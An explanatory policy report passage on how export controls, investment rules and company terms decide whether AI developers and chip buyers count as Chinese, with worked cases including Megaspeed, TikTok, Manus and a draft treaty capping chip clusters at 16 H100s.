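The American host in the worked case runs the Singapore company's model on its own servers. Customers' prompts go to the host, not to the Singapore company or its parent in Shenzhen. If the host closes, another company can run the same file.

The bans that name only DeepSeek don't apply unless the Singapore company built its model from DeepSeek's. If it did, the DHS order would require civilian agencies to remove the host's service too. The Kansas law would cover the model only if the Chinese state controlled it, and nothing in the example suggests that. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the fact that an American company provides the model would matter. Under Section 1532, the developer matters instead, so the answer depends on whether a Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner is under foreign influence.

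In Europe, the Singapore company is normally the model's provider, because it published the weights for anyone to download, including Europeans. The host is the provider of the AI system, such as a chatbot, that it builds on the model. But suppose the Singapore company tried to avoid the AI Act with a license that clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a host that still built the model into a system and offered that system in Europe would become the model's provider too. It would then have to document a model it didn't train or modify, and it would probably also be breaching the license.

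Moving the servers from Ohio to Frankfurt would change none of this, since the Act already applies to what the host offers in Europe. The move would satisfy a German customer whose contract only requires data to stay in Germany. A customer worried about American court orders would still have to find another operator, or download the weights and run the model without the host.

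## Deciding which companies count as foreign

Whether the Singapore company may rent 1,000 chips, use Claude or supply the Pentagon depends partly on whether it counts as Chinese. Most of its profits belong to a company in Shenzhen, but its directors could honestly say that it isn't Chinese, because it is registered and has its office in Singapore. Laws and contracts use different tests to decide the question, so a seller must collect different evidence for each.

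### Six tests and the evidence for them

The place of incorporation is the country under whose law a company exists. A seller can look it up in a public register in minutes, but it reveals little about who runs the company. This test counts Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group, as a Cayman Islands company because its top holding company is incorporated there, even though its main offices are in Hangzhou.

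A company's headquarters is where its managers run it from. Publicly traded companies usually give the address of their main executive offices in their filings. For a private company, the seller has to find out where the senior managers work and where the board meets. A registered address is weak evidence, because it may belong to an accountant or a mailbox service.

To apply a test based on the ultimate parent's headquarters, the seller first has to trace the chain of ownership to the company at the top. Greenberg Traurig advises exporters of advanced chips to do this before shipment. Singapore's company register would show the Shenzhen company as a shareholder, but the seller would have to search Chinese records to find out who owns that company. Singapore also requires companies to report the people who ultimately control them, but only public authorities can see that information.

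Tests of ownership share need a percentage at every level of the chain. Tests of control depend on who can direct the company's decisions, which may have little to do with shares. For example, Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, so many Chinese internet groups have a Cayman company that raises money from foreign investors and controls the Chinese business through contracts. The evidence for control is in shareholder agreements, loan terms and rights to appoint directors. These documents are private, and a seller who asks for them may not get them all.

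Finally, a rule can depend on the nationality of a company's staff, as the deemed export rule does. The seller then needs to know the citizenship and immigration status of each person who will use the technology, regardless of who owns the company.

Of the five tests for companies, those that come closest to identifying who makes the decisions are generally the hardest to verify. This is probably why so many rules use headquarters or a fixed percentage, although neither measures control directly.

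### Headquarters in the American chip rules

Since November 2023, the American license requirement for advanced chips has depended partly on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 guidance doesn't define "headquarters" or specify how large a stake makes a company a parent.

The November 2026 rule uses the same test, but BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China, Macau or the other countries concerned. They therefore have to investigate more than the facts that trigger the license requirement.

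Suppose investors in Beijing own 20% of a Norwegian company that wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Norway. If the company and its ultimate parent are both headquartered in Norway, that stake doesn't create a license requirement. But if the same investors also appoint three of the five directors, the seller has reason to ask whether managers in Beijing run the company. BIS seems to intend the ownership inquiry as a check on where the headquarters is, not as a second legal test, but it could have made this much clearer. A cautious seller may refuse any customer with a Chinese shareholder.

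The rule also uses the location of a company's headquarters to decide which buyers are exempt from the license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. Amazon's subsidiary in Malaysia can therefore qualify, but a Malaysian bank can't, and neither can an independent company that an American citizen runs from Kuala Lumpur.

A company can count as both American and Chinese. If the Shenzhen parent had a subsidiary headquartered in California, and that subsidiary ordered H100s for Malaysia, it would seem to qualify for the American exemption. But it would still need a license because its parent is Chinese, since the exemption removes only the license requirement for the five countries.

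### Adding up to 50%

American rules based on ownership share usually set the threshold at 50%. The Treasury Department already applied such a rule to companies owned by people and businesses under its sanctions, according to the law firm Fenwick. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted one for the Entity List. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

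This calculation counts only stakes held by companies named on the list, whatever their country. A Chinese company's stake is ignored if that company isn't listed, even if it owns all of the company in question.

The stakes that different listed owners hold in a company are added together, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025). If the total reaches 50%, the company also becomes a restricted owner, and its stakes in other companies count in full. In the table, L and M are listed companies, and B and C are unlisted foreign companies. The economic interest is the share of C's profits that ultimately belongs to listed owners.

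| Who owns what | Share of C that counts | Economic interest in C | Do the restrictions reach C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L owns 30% of C and M owns 25% | 30% + 25% = 55% | 55% | Yes |
| L owns 60% of B, which owns 50% of C | 50% | 60% × 50% = 30% | Yes |
| L owns 60% of B, which owns 30% of C; L also owns 20% of C directly | 30% + 20% = 50% | 18% + 20% = 38% | Yes |
| L owns 49% of B, which owns all of C | 0% | 49% | No |

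The rule approximates L's influence over a company rather than its share of the profit. This is why, in the second and fourth rows, the restrictions cover a company in which L has a 30% interest but not one in which it has 49%. With 60% of B, L can normally choose B's directors, who decide how B votes its entire stake in C, so multiplying the percentages would understate L's power.

The approximation gets worse in long chains. If L owns 50% of a company, which owns 50% of another, and so on for four levels, L's economic interest in the last company is only 6.25%, but the restrictions still apply. An owner with exactly 50% can usually block decisions but can't make them alone, so L may not control any company in the chain.

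In the fourth row, by contrast, the restrictions cover neither B nor C. But if thousands of small investors hold the other 51% of B, L probably decides who runs B and therefore C. A fixed percentage gives a seller a clear answer once the seller knows who owns the company, but it wrongly includes some companies and wrongly excludes others.

### The Affiliates Rule and its two suspensions

Before the Affiliates Rule, restrictions on a listed company covered only foreign operations that were not "legally distinct" from it, such as branch offices, according to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025). A listed manufacturer's branch in Dubai was therefore covered, but its subsidiary in the same building generally wasn't. The manufacturer could set up a new subsidiary whenever it wanted to place an order, although an exporter who knew the goods were really for the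 manufacturer would still have broken the law by shipping them.

The new rule took effect on September 29, 2025, but BIS suspended it six weeks later, on November 10, for one year (Federal Register, 2025). President Trump and President Xi had just met in South Korea, and China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). During the suspension, Entity List restrictions apply only to the companies and addresses on the list. Kharon (2025), a company that sells ownership data, warned exporters that BIS would still pursue front companies and shell structures.

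The rule was due to return on November 9, 2026. Four days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. The agency gave no reason and said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce, a link that seems likely given how the first suspension came about.

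As of early December 2026, the rule is therefore still suspended, and it will come back in January unless BIS acts again. The suspension doesn't affect the headquarters test for chips. If BIS put the Shenzhen parent on the Entity List today, an American exporter could still send the Singapore company ordinary servers without a license, provided they weren't really for the parent. The exporter would need a license to send H100s, as it does now.

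This history weakens the case for the rule as a security measure, because the risk that a listed company will buy through subsidiaries remained after China relaxed its controls on metals. But a government may reasonably give up some security in one area for something it needs more, and having many Chinese companies on the Entity List gives it concessions to offer in exchange.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

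A private company can restrict whom it serves without waiting for a government to act. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China and some other places, and in September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies controlled by owners there, wherever those companies operate. The change expressly covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

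Anthropic argued that companies under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to support the military or distill them into rival models. A Chinese owner could make a subsidiary in Singapore do the same things, so a rule based only on the user's location would have been too narrow for Anthropic's purpose.

Unlike the Affiliates Rule, Anthropic's rule starts from the owner's country, so a Chinese owner counts even if no government has listed it. If a listed Chinese owner holds exactly 50% of a company, the company meets the Affiliates Rule's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic can still refuse that company because its rule also covers control by other means. This makes the rule harder to avoid, but also harder for customers to predict.

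The consequences differ too. A customer that breaks Anthropic's terms can lose its account or face a lawsuit, but the breach alone isn't an export offense. A customer that Anthropic refuses can't apply for a license, so it has to persuade Anthropic or use another developer's model.

Enforcement depends heavily on what customers disclose. Anthropic can ask a large business for its ownership structure before signing a contract, but someone opening a small account with a credit card may never mention an employer. An ownership term by itself does little to stop a customer willing to lie, as the network of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described in 2026 shows. It is more effective against established companies, whose lawyers read the terms and whose owners appear in public filings.

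### The Singapore company at 60% and at 45%

Nearly every ownership test gives the same result if the Shenzhen company owns 60% of the Singapore company, but the results start to differ if it owns 45%.

| Test | Result at 60% | Result at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singaporean | Singaporean |
| Headquarters | Singaporean | Singaporean |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Chinese, on the natural reading | Depends on the other owners |
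| Share of at least 50% | Chinese | Not Chinese |
| Control | Almost certainly Chinese | Depends on votes and contracts |
| Nationality of staff | Different for each employee | Different for each employee |

The share test in the table uses the owner's country, as Anthropic does. The Affiliates Rule would not apply at either percentage, because the Shenzhen company is not on the Entity List.

The ultimate parent depends on who holds the other 55%. If a single Singaporean company does, that company is clearly the parent. If the rest belongs to thousands of small investors who rarely vote, the Shenzhen company probably decides every election of directors. IFRS 10, the international accounting standard on when one company controls another, gives two similar examples. An investor with 45% of the votes lacks control if two others hold 26% each, because those two can together outvote it. If eleven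 others hold 5% each, the percentages alone don't show whether the investor has control, so an accountant has to look at other facts, such as how the shareholders have voted before.

BIS hasn't told exporters to use accounting standards for this purpose, but the comparison shows how much a seller might have to know. A contract could also outweigh the ownership percentages, for instance if the Singaporean shareholders had promised to vote as the Shenzhen company instructed.

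A 45% stake also warrants a closer look, even under a strict 50% rule. Mondaq advises exporters to flag deals with companies in which listed parties hold minority stakes. This is sensible because a listed party that recently cut its stake from 60% to 45% may have sold the shares to a friend.

### A company that moves, and a fund with many investors

Suppose the two founders of an AI company in Shenzhen own it directly. They move to Singapore with the finance and legal staff, set up a holding company there, and transfer the Chinese company to it. The 300 engineers stay in Shenzhen. The group now has a Singaporean ultimate parent, run from Singapore, although the same people own it and the same engineers do the work.

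Under the November 2026 rule, a data center in Malaysia could then rent computing power to the holding company without counting it toward the limit for Chinese customers. But the subsidiary in Shenzhen still has its headquarters in China. If the holding company rents 1,000 H100s and lets the engineers in Shenzhen train models on them, the data center is providing indirect access to a Chinese company. The move therefore helps only if the group also moves the work out of China, or if the data center doesn't find out who is using the chips.

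Moving to Hong Kong instead wouldn't help, because American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes. The Singapore company in the worked case wouldn't benefit from moving to Dublin either, because its parent would still be in Shenzhen.

Read literally, Anthropic's percentage test would also count none of the founders' shares, because the founders are individuals, not companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic could still argue that the group is under Chinese control through its engineers and its Chinese subsidiary. A test based on the founders' nationality would give the same result after the move, but it would also cover a Chinese citizen who had lived in Singapore for 30 years.

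An investment fund separates ownership from control more completely. For example, a manager in Singapore might run a fund in which 40 Chinese companies each hold 2% and Singaporean companies hold the remaining 20%. The fund might own 70% of a startup in Jakarta. Investors in such a fund normally have no say in what it buys or how its companies operate.

The headquarters tests point to Singapore because the manager works there. But Chinese companies have an indirect interest of 80% × 70% = 56% in the startup, which is enough for Anthropic to refuse it service. Under the Affiliates Rule, the 40 investors would count only if they were on the Entity List. If 25 of them were, they would together own 50% of the fund, and the restrictions would pass to the fund and then to the startup, even though the 25 had never met.

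If the manager worked in Shenzhen and all the investors were American pension funds, the results would be reversed. A Chinese manager would make every decision even though Chinese companies owned none of the fund. For a rule meant to prevent military use of AI, the second fund is more worrying, because a government can put pressure on the person who makes its decisions. A share test is better suited to a rule meant to keep profits from a country's companies.

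In both cases the evidence is hard to get. Funds rarely disclose their investors, so a seller may have to rely on a letter from the fund's manager.

### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, shows how these tests work when the facts are in dispute. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces the company's formal history. Megaspeed was founded in September 2015 as 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023, when its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has owned all of it since November 2023. Singapore's records list Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both companies.

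So Megaspeed and its immediate parent are both incorporated in Singapore. Where their managers work is less clear. Reporters from *The Straits Times* visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 and found an interior design firm. A chip seller who had relied on that address would have had very little evidence of a headquarters there, though the visit doesn't show that anyone ran Swiftdata from China.

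The list of directors was also a poor guide to who ran the business. According to Liang, Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed from March to November 2023. But Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments described Huang as its chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025.

Megaspeed's most relevant reported connection with China is its customer Apex, a Singapore company. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) says that Apex belongs to a Cayman company owned by Alibaba. The article cites Bloomberg's finding that Apex prepaid Megaspeed up to about $474 million under a 2024 agreement. It also cites a Reuters source who put Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies at about $4.2 billion, with assets as collateral.

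If these reports are correct, Alibaba is a very important customer that has paid hundreds of millions of dollars in advance. That may give it a lot of influence, but it has no ownership share. Apex is much easier to classify. It is incorporated in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so chips bought for Apex have needed a license since 2023, and a data center that rents to Apex now has to count the computing power toward the 12 million TPP limit.

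On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex, Swiftdata and four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Exporters need a license to send them anything subject to the export regulations, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS doesn't say in the rule that any diversion has occurred.

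Some news reports are less careful, such as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), which describes Megaspeed as a firm that American authorities allege has diverted chips to China. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. By late November 2026 there were no reports of criminal charges, and Singapore's investigation was continuing.

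Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake.

The suspicion also covers two activities, sending chips to China and renting them to Chinese companies. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of renting them. Evidence that Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba is therefore not evidence that it shipped chips to China.

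The listing also shows the practical effect of suspending the Affiliates Rule. With the rule in force, an entry for Swiftdata would have covered Megaspeed and any subsidiaries that were at least half owned. Because the rule is suspended, BIS had to name each company. If the group sets up a new subsidiary, the restrictions won't apply to it until BIS adds it to the list. Apex would have needed its own entry either way, since Swiftdata doesn't own it. The entry for Apex doesn't restrict Alibaba, because the Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only from owners to their subsidiaries.

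### Evasion, burden and discrimination

A common objection to ownership tests is that companies can restructure to avoid them. A listed company with 60% of a subsidiary can sell 11% and keep 49%. Lowering the limit to 25% wouldn't solve this, since the company could keep 24%. It would also restrict many more businesses that the listed company doesn't control.

But if the listed company sells to an independent buyer, it may lose the power to direct the subsidiary, and that loss is much of what the rule is meant to achieve. The rule fails when the buyer secretly follows the seller's instructions, or when the remaining owners are too scattered to resist the seller. BIS can deal with the first problem by investigating and the second by listing the subsidiary by name. Both take time, and a shell company may need to exist for only a few months to receive a large shipment of chips.

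The burden on sellers is a more persuasive objection. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025) argues that exporters can't comply without tracing a foreign customer's ownership all the way to the top. If they can't determine the ownership percentages precisely, the most restrictive Entity List requirements apply, according to Thompson Coburn (2025). A small reseller may lose a sale because a customer's shareholder in another country doesn't respond to its questions.

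BIS says in the rule's Federal Register summary (2025) that it chose 50% to match the Treasury's practice and so limit the extra work. The shared threshold helps a bank or large exporter that already pays for ownership data. It helps less with companies that appear only on the Entity List, because Treasury's rule gave sellers no reason to trace those companies' subsidiaries.

The seriousness of this burden depends mainly on what the seller is exporting. An order for 1,000 H100s is worth tens of millions of dollars, so spending a few thousand on lawyers and corporate records adds little to the cost. The same research could cost more than the profit on a replacement fan. Since an Entity List entry can cover every item subject to the regulations, the objection is much stronger against the Affiliates Rule than against a headquarters test limited to advanced chips.

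The remaining objection is that these tests penalize people for their nationality rather than their actions. In the worked case, the Singaporean shareholders who own 40% bear the same restrictions as the Shenzhen parent, even if the company has never worked for any military. Defenders reply that the tests address legal exposure. A government can give orders to a company headquartered in its territory, and that company can pass them on to its subsidiaries, whatever anyone intends.

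That reply justifies treating companies differently by headquarters better than it justifies treating individuals differently by citizenship. Under a headquarters test, a Danish company that employs Chinese engineers still counts as Danish, while a staff test would restrict those engineers even if they hadn't lived in China since childhood. The reply also justifies a license requirement better than a flat refusal, because an official reviewing an application can consider the company's business and safeguards.

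Companies trying to comply can also discriminate in ways that no rule requires. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the US Justice Department's claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizen workers. It had unnecessarily required green card holders to show a foreign passport. A chip seller under pressure to investigate Chinese ownership could similarly turn away a Singaporean company because its director has a Chinese name. BIS could reduce that risk by publishing a list of documents that are normally enough, such as a current share register and a signed statement of where the ultimate parent's managers work.

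## Limits on owning AI companies, models and chips

Governments also restrict ownership, for example by barring Americans from investing in a Chinese AI developer or by pressing a Chinese company to sell its American business.

In the worked case, the Shenzhen parent owns shares in the Singapore company, which owns assets such as its software and contracts. The Australian company owns the chips. It is harder to say who owns the model, because so many people may have a copy.

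Owning something is also different from controlling, possessing or profiting from it, so a rule that forbids only one of these can leave the others legal. The Singapore company controls what the chips do for 90 days without owning or holding them. The American host possesses a copy of the weights and makes money from it, but owns no part of the company that trained them.

### American investment in Chinese developers

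Since January 2025, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) has required Americans to report some investments in Chinese AI companies and barred them from making others. The rule applies to American citizens, green card holders, American companies and anyone in the United States.

An investor first has to find out whether the company counts as Chinese. It does if it is incorporated or has its headquarters or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau. It also does if Chinese companies or citizens together hold at least 50% of its shares, votes or board power. The owners' citizenship therefore matters here, unlike under the chip rules. If two founders from Shenzhen move to Singapore and still own most of their company, it remains Chinese for an American investor unless they become American citizens or permanent residents.

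The investor then has to find out what the company does. If it developed an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. The investment is illegal if the training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Regardless of the amount of computing, the rule forbids investment in a company that develops AI for military use or mass surveillance, and requires notification if the AI is meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots.

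The rule can also cover a company that does no AI work itself, if it holds a stake in a Chinese developer and that developer accounts for more than half of the company's revenue, profit or spending. Without this provision, an American could avoid the rule by investing in a holding company that has a stake in the developer.

Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy 5% of the Singapore company. The company counts as Chinese because its Shenzhen parent owns 60% of it, and training its model took 3.1 × 10^24 operations, so the fund may invest but has to notify the Treasury. If the model had been trained mainly on protein sequences, the same purchase would be illegal. If the parent owned 45% and no other Chinese investor held shares, the fund would not normally have to report the purchase.

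Under the rule, Americans may still buy shares in Chinese AI companies that trade on a stock exchange, as long as the shares come with no more than the usual rights of a small shareholder. They may also make ordinary loans to these companies, but a loan counts as an investment if it gives the lender a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.

These exemptions fit the program's stated purpose fairly well. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), part of the concern is the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment and help companies succeed. Someone who buys 100 shares through a broker can't introduce a company to customers and engineers the way a venture capitalist on a startup's board can. The buyer also usually pays the previous shareholder, so the company gets no new money.

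### The October 2026 proposal

On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed replacing this system. The proposal would ban investment in covered companies that develop any "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition would include anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. Dropping the thresholds brings in efficient models that would have fallen below them, but it also treats a warehouse robot like a frontier language model.

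*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American could therefore be barred from putting $60,000 into a private robot maker in Shenzhen but allowed to buy $60 million of a listed AI developer's shares. This makes much more sense if the Treasury is worried about the advice and connections that investors bring than if it is worried about their money.

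It is unclear how much investment a ban would stop. The Treasury received only about 100 notifications for chips and AI combined in the program's first 21 months. That suggests few deals, though some investors probably avoided China altogether.

The proposal also puts more weight on control. As Rhodium Group describes it, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management "by contract, or otherwise". Its principal place of business could be wherever its main activities are, regardless of its stated headquarters. A group with a head office in Singapore and 300 engineers in Shenzhen would have trouble showing that its principal place of business is outside China. The Singapore company might also be covered if a Chinese shareholder with a 45% stake ran it.

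In December 2025 Congress wrote the program into statute as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions* says the act replaces the test based on revenue and spending with one that covers companies at least 50% owned by a covered company. The restrictions would then extend to a developer's subsidiaries instead of its shareholders.

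None of this is in force yet. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the existing rule continues until the Treasury finishes the new one, which is due by March 13, 2027 and won't be retroactive. The proposal would also add Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the countries covered. The act's provisions last seven years (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*).

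### Foreign investment in American developers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Its regulations define control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it, and set no minimum stake. An investor with 15% of the votes and a veto over the budget might have control, while one with 30% and no such rights might not.

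A 2018 law allowed the committee to also review small stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the stake comes with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. If the Shenzhen parent bought 4% of an American chip designer and got an observer's seat on the board, the committee could examine the deal. A 4% stake with none of these rights would normally fall outside its powers.

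The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals individually rather than banning categories of owners. It can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a purchase or order the buyer to sell. In February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a way to speed up reviews for investors it already knows (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026).

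The main gap is that reviews generally cover only investments in existing American businesses. A Chinese developer that opened its own laboratory in California and hired 50 engineers would get access to American talent without buying a company. The Trump administration said in February 2025 that it wanted more power over such new ventures.

### TikTok and its algorithm

The best-known attempt to force a sale involved TikTok, the video app built by the Chinese company ByteDance. A law of April 2024 made it illegal for American app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain the app unless ByteDance carried out a "qualified divestiture". ByteDance could keep TikTok, but would lose its American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while he sought a buyer.

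The law names ByteDance and TikTok, but it also has a general definition of an app that a foreign adversary controls. The definition covers companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies in which owners based there hold at least 20%, and companies that are subject to such an owner's direction or control. The 20% threshold is much stricter than the usual 50%. Congress might have wanted a stricter threshold because of companies like ByteDance, which has said that global investors own about 60% of it. A test based only on who holds a majority of shares would not count ByteDance as Chinese.

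A divestiture qualifies only if the president determines that it meets two conditions. The app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control, and the deal must rule out any operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

The main obstacle to a sale was the algorithm that chooses the videos each user sees. In August 2020 China had added personalized recommendation technology to its list of technologies that companies may export only with a license. The American law concerned ownership and control of a business, but ByteDance could sell shares in TikTok's American business and still be unable, under Chinese law, to hand over the software that made it valuable.

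ByteDance argued in court that this made a sale unworkable. But the American law let ByteDance keep the algorithm as long as it stopped cooperating in running it. A buyer that took the brand and the users and wrote new software would have met that condition most clearly. Frank McCourt, an American businessman, offered to buy TikTok on roughly those terms. The objection to this approach was commercial, since users might leave if the recommendations got worse.

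Under the deal that closed in January 2026, a new joint venture runs TikTok in the United States. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, other investors hold about 35%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm, retrains it on American users' data and runs it in Oracle's cloud. Trump had determined in September 2025 that a deal of this kind would be a qualified divestiture.

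The 19.9% stake meets the ownership limit by a tenth of a percentage point. It is less certain that the algorithm arrangement complies. If ByteDance delivered one copy and has nothing more to do with it, one can argue that it isn't cooperating in the operation. That argument is weak if ByteDance supplies updates or can withdraw the license, and John Moolenaar worried about this kind of continued reliance. ByteDance's side also kept e-commerce and advertising in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on any operational relationship. The deal seems to me to fit the percentage limit much better than the rest of the law, but Congress left the decision to the president, who has already made it.

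The general part of the law would probably not cover a chatbot such as DeepSeek's. It applies to apps with more than a million monthly users that let people see what other users have posted, and chatbot users normally see only their own conversations.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

China also restricts who may own AI companies, and in 2026 it undid Meta's completed purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the startup behind Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it turned Manus into a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

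American rules on outbound investment would have favored Meta's purchase of Manus, because they exempt a purchase in which an American buys out every Chinese owner and the company stops being Chinese as a result. Meta had said that no Chinese ownership would remain. The small stake that Benchmark Capital, an American venture firm, took in Manus was more of a problem. Rhodium Group notes that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing that investment, and thinks the wider definitions in the October proposal are probably meant to prevent a repeat.

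A complete buyout was the worst outcome for China because it took a successful company entirely out of Chinese hands. Officials began investigating soon after Meta announced its purchase of Manus. In the spring of 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, reportedly told Meta to reverse it (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*, 2026). Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

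Manus was a Singapore company and Meta is American, so a test based on incorporation or headquarters would have given China no say. China based its claim on Manus's Chinese origins. China's practical power probably came from the founders' ties to the country and from Meta's interest in good relations with Beijing, since many of its advertisers are Chinese.

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind down their use of Manus, whose founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On August 11, Manus told some users it would delete the data they had created since December 29, the date of the acquisition. At the beginning of September, it was operating independently again under its original founders (TechNode, 2026, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*).

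Manus's founders had regained control of the company before the public knew who would hold its shares. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) described the future shareholders as unresolved and mentioned talk that the Chinese internet company Tencent might become the largest.

China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus a "rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal. Such a reversal can return shares and delete files, but it can't erase what Meta's engineers learned over several months about how the product worked.

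### Owning a copy

A forced sale works even less well when the asset is a model. If a government made the Shenzhen parent sell its 60% of the Singapore company, the parent would lose its dividends and votes but could still use the published weights, like everyone else. Even with a closed model, the seller can secretly keep a copy without affecting the buyer's, so nobody would notice. The sale would mainly affect who controls the next model.

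A government could instead forbid people to possess particular weights, but it could hardly enforce the ban for an open-weight model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose some of the strictest controls on AI, but even they accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights already released. They would limit further training of those models and focus on controlling chips.

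### A limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if it is built with methods like today's. Their draft treaty, published in November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

The draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (253,184 TPP) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move all its covered clusters to declared sites that inspectors can visit.

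This limit applies to possessing chips outside monitored sites, not to owning them, so a company could own 100,000 chips if it kept them in a declared data center. The draft restricts ownership itself only for countries that don't join, which it would bar from owning or operating chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. In a book published two months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute had suggested a limit of eight of the top chips from 2024.

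The number is low compared with other rules. BIS's November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP is about 47 times higher.

A university laboratory with two servers of eight H100s each would be exactly at the limit and could keep them without inspection. A third such server in the same building would put it over the limit, an example the draft itself gives. The draft makes no exception for separate owners, so servers belonging to two unconnected departments could together form a covered cluster. Broken chips also count until the authorities certify their destruction.

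Fewer of the newer chips fit under the limit. A single server with eight B200s has about 288,000 TPP, which exceeds it. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could keep nine of them. The laboratory would have to either move its machines to a declared site, where it could still use them over a network, or give some up.

Even a laboratory below the limit would face restrictions on training. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit values would pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, so a doctoral student could need approval from both countries for a three-week experiment. The same chips would take about five years to pass 10^24.

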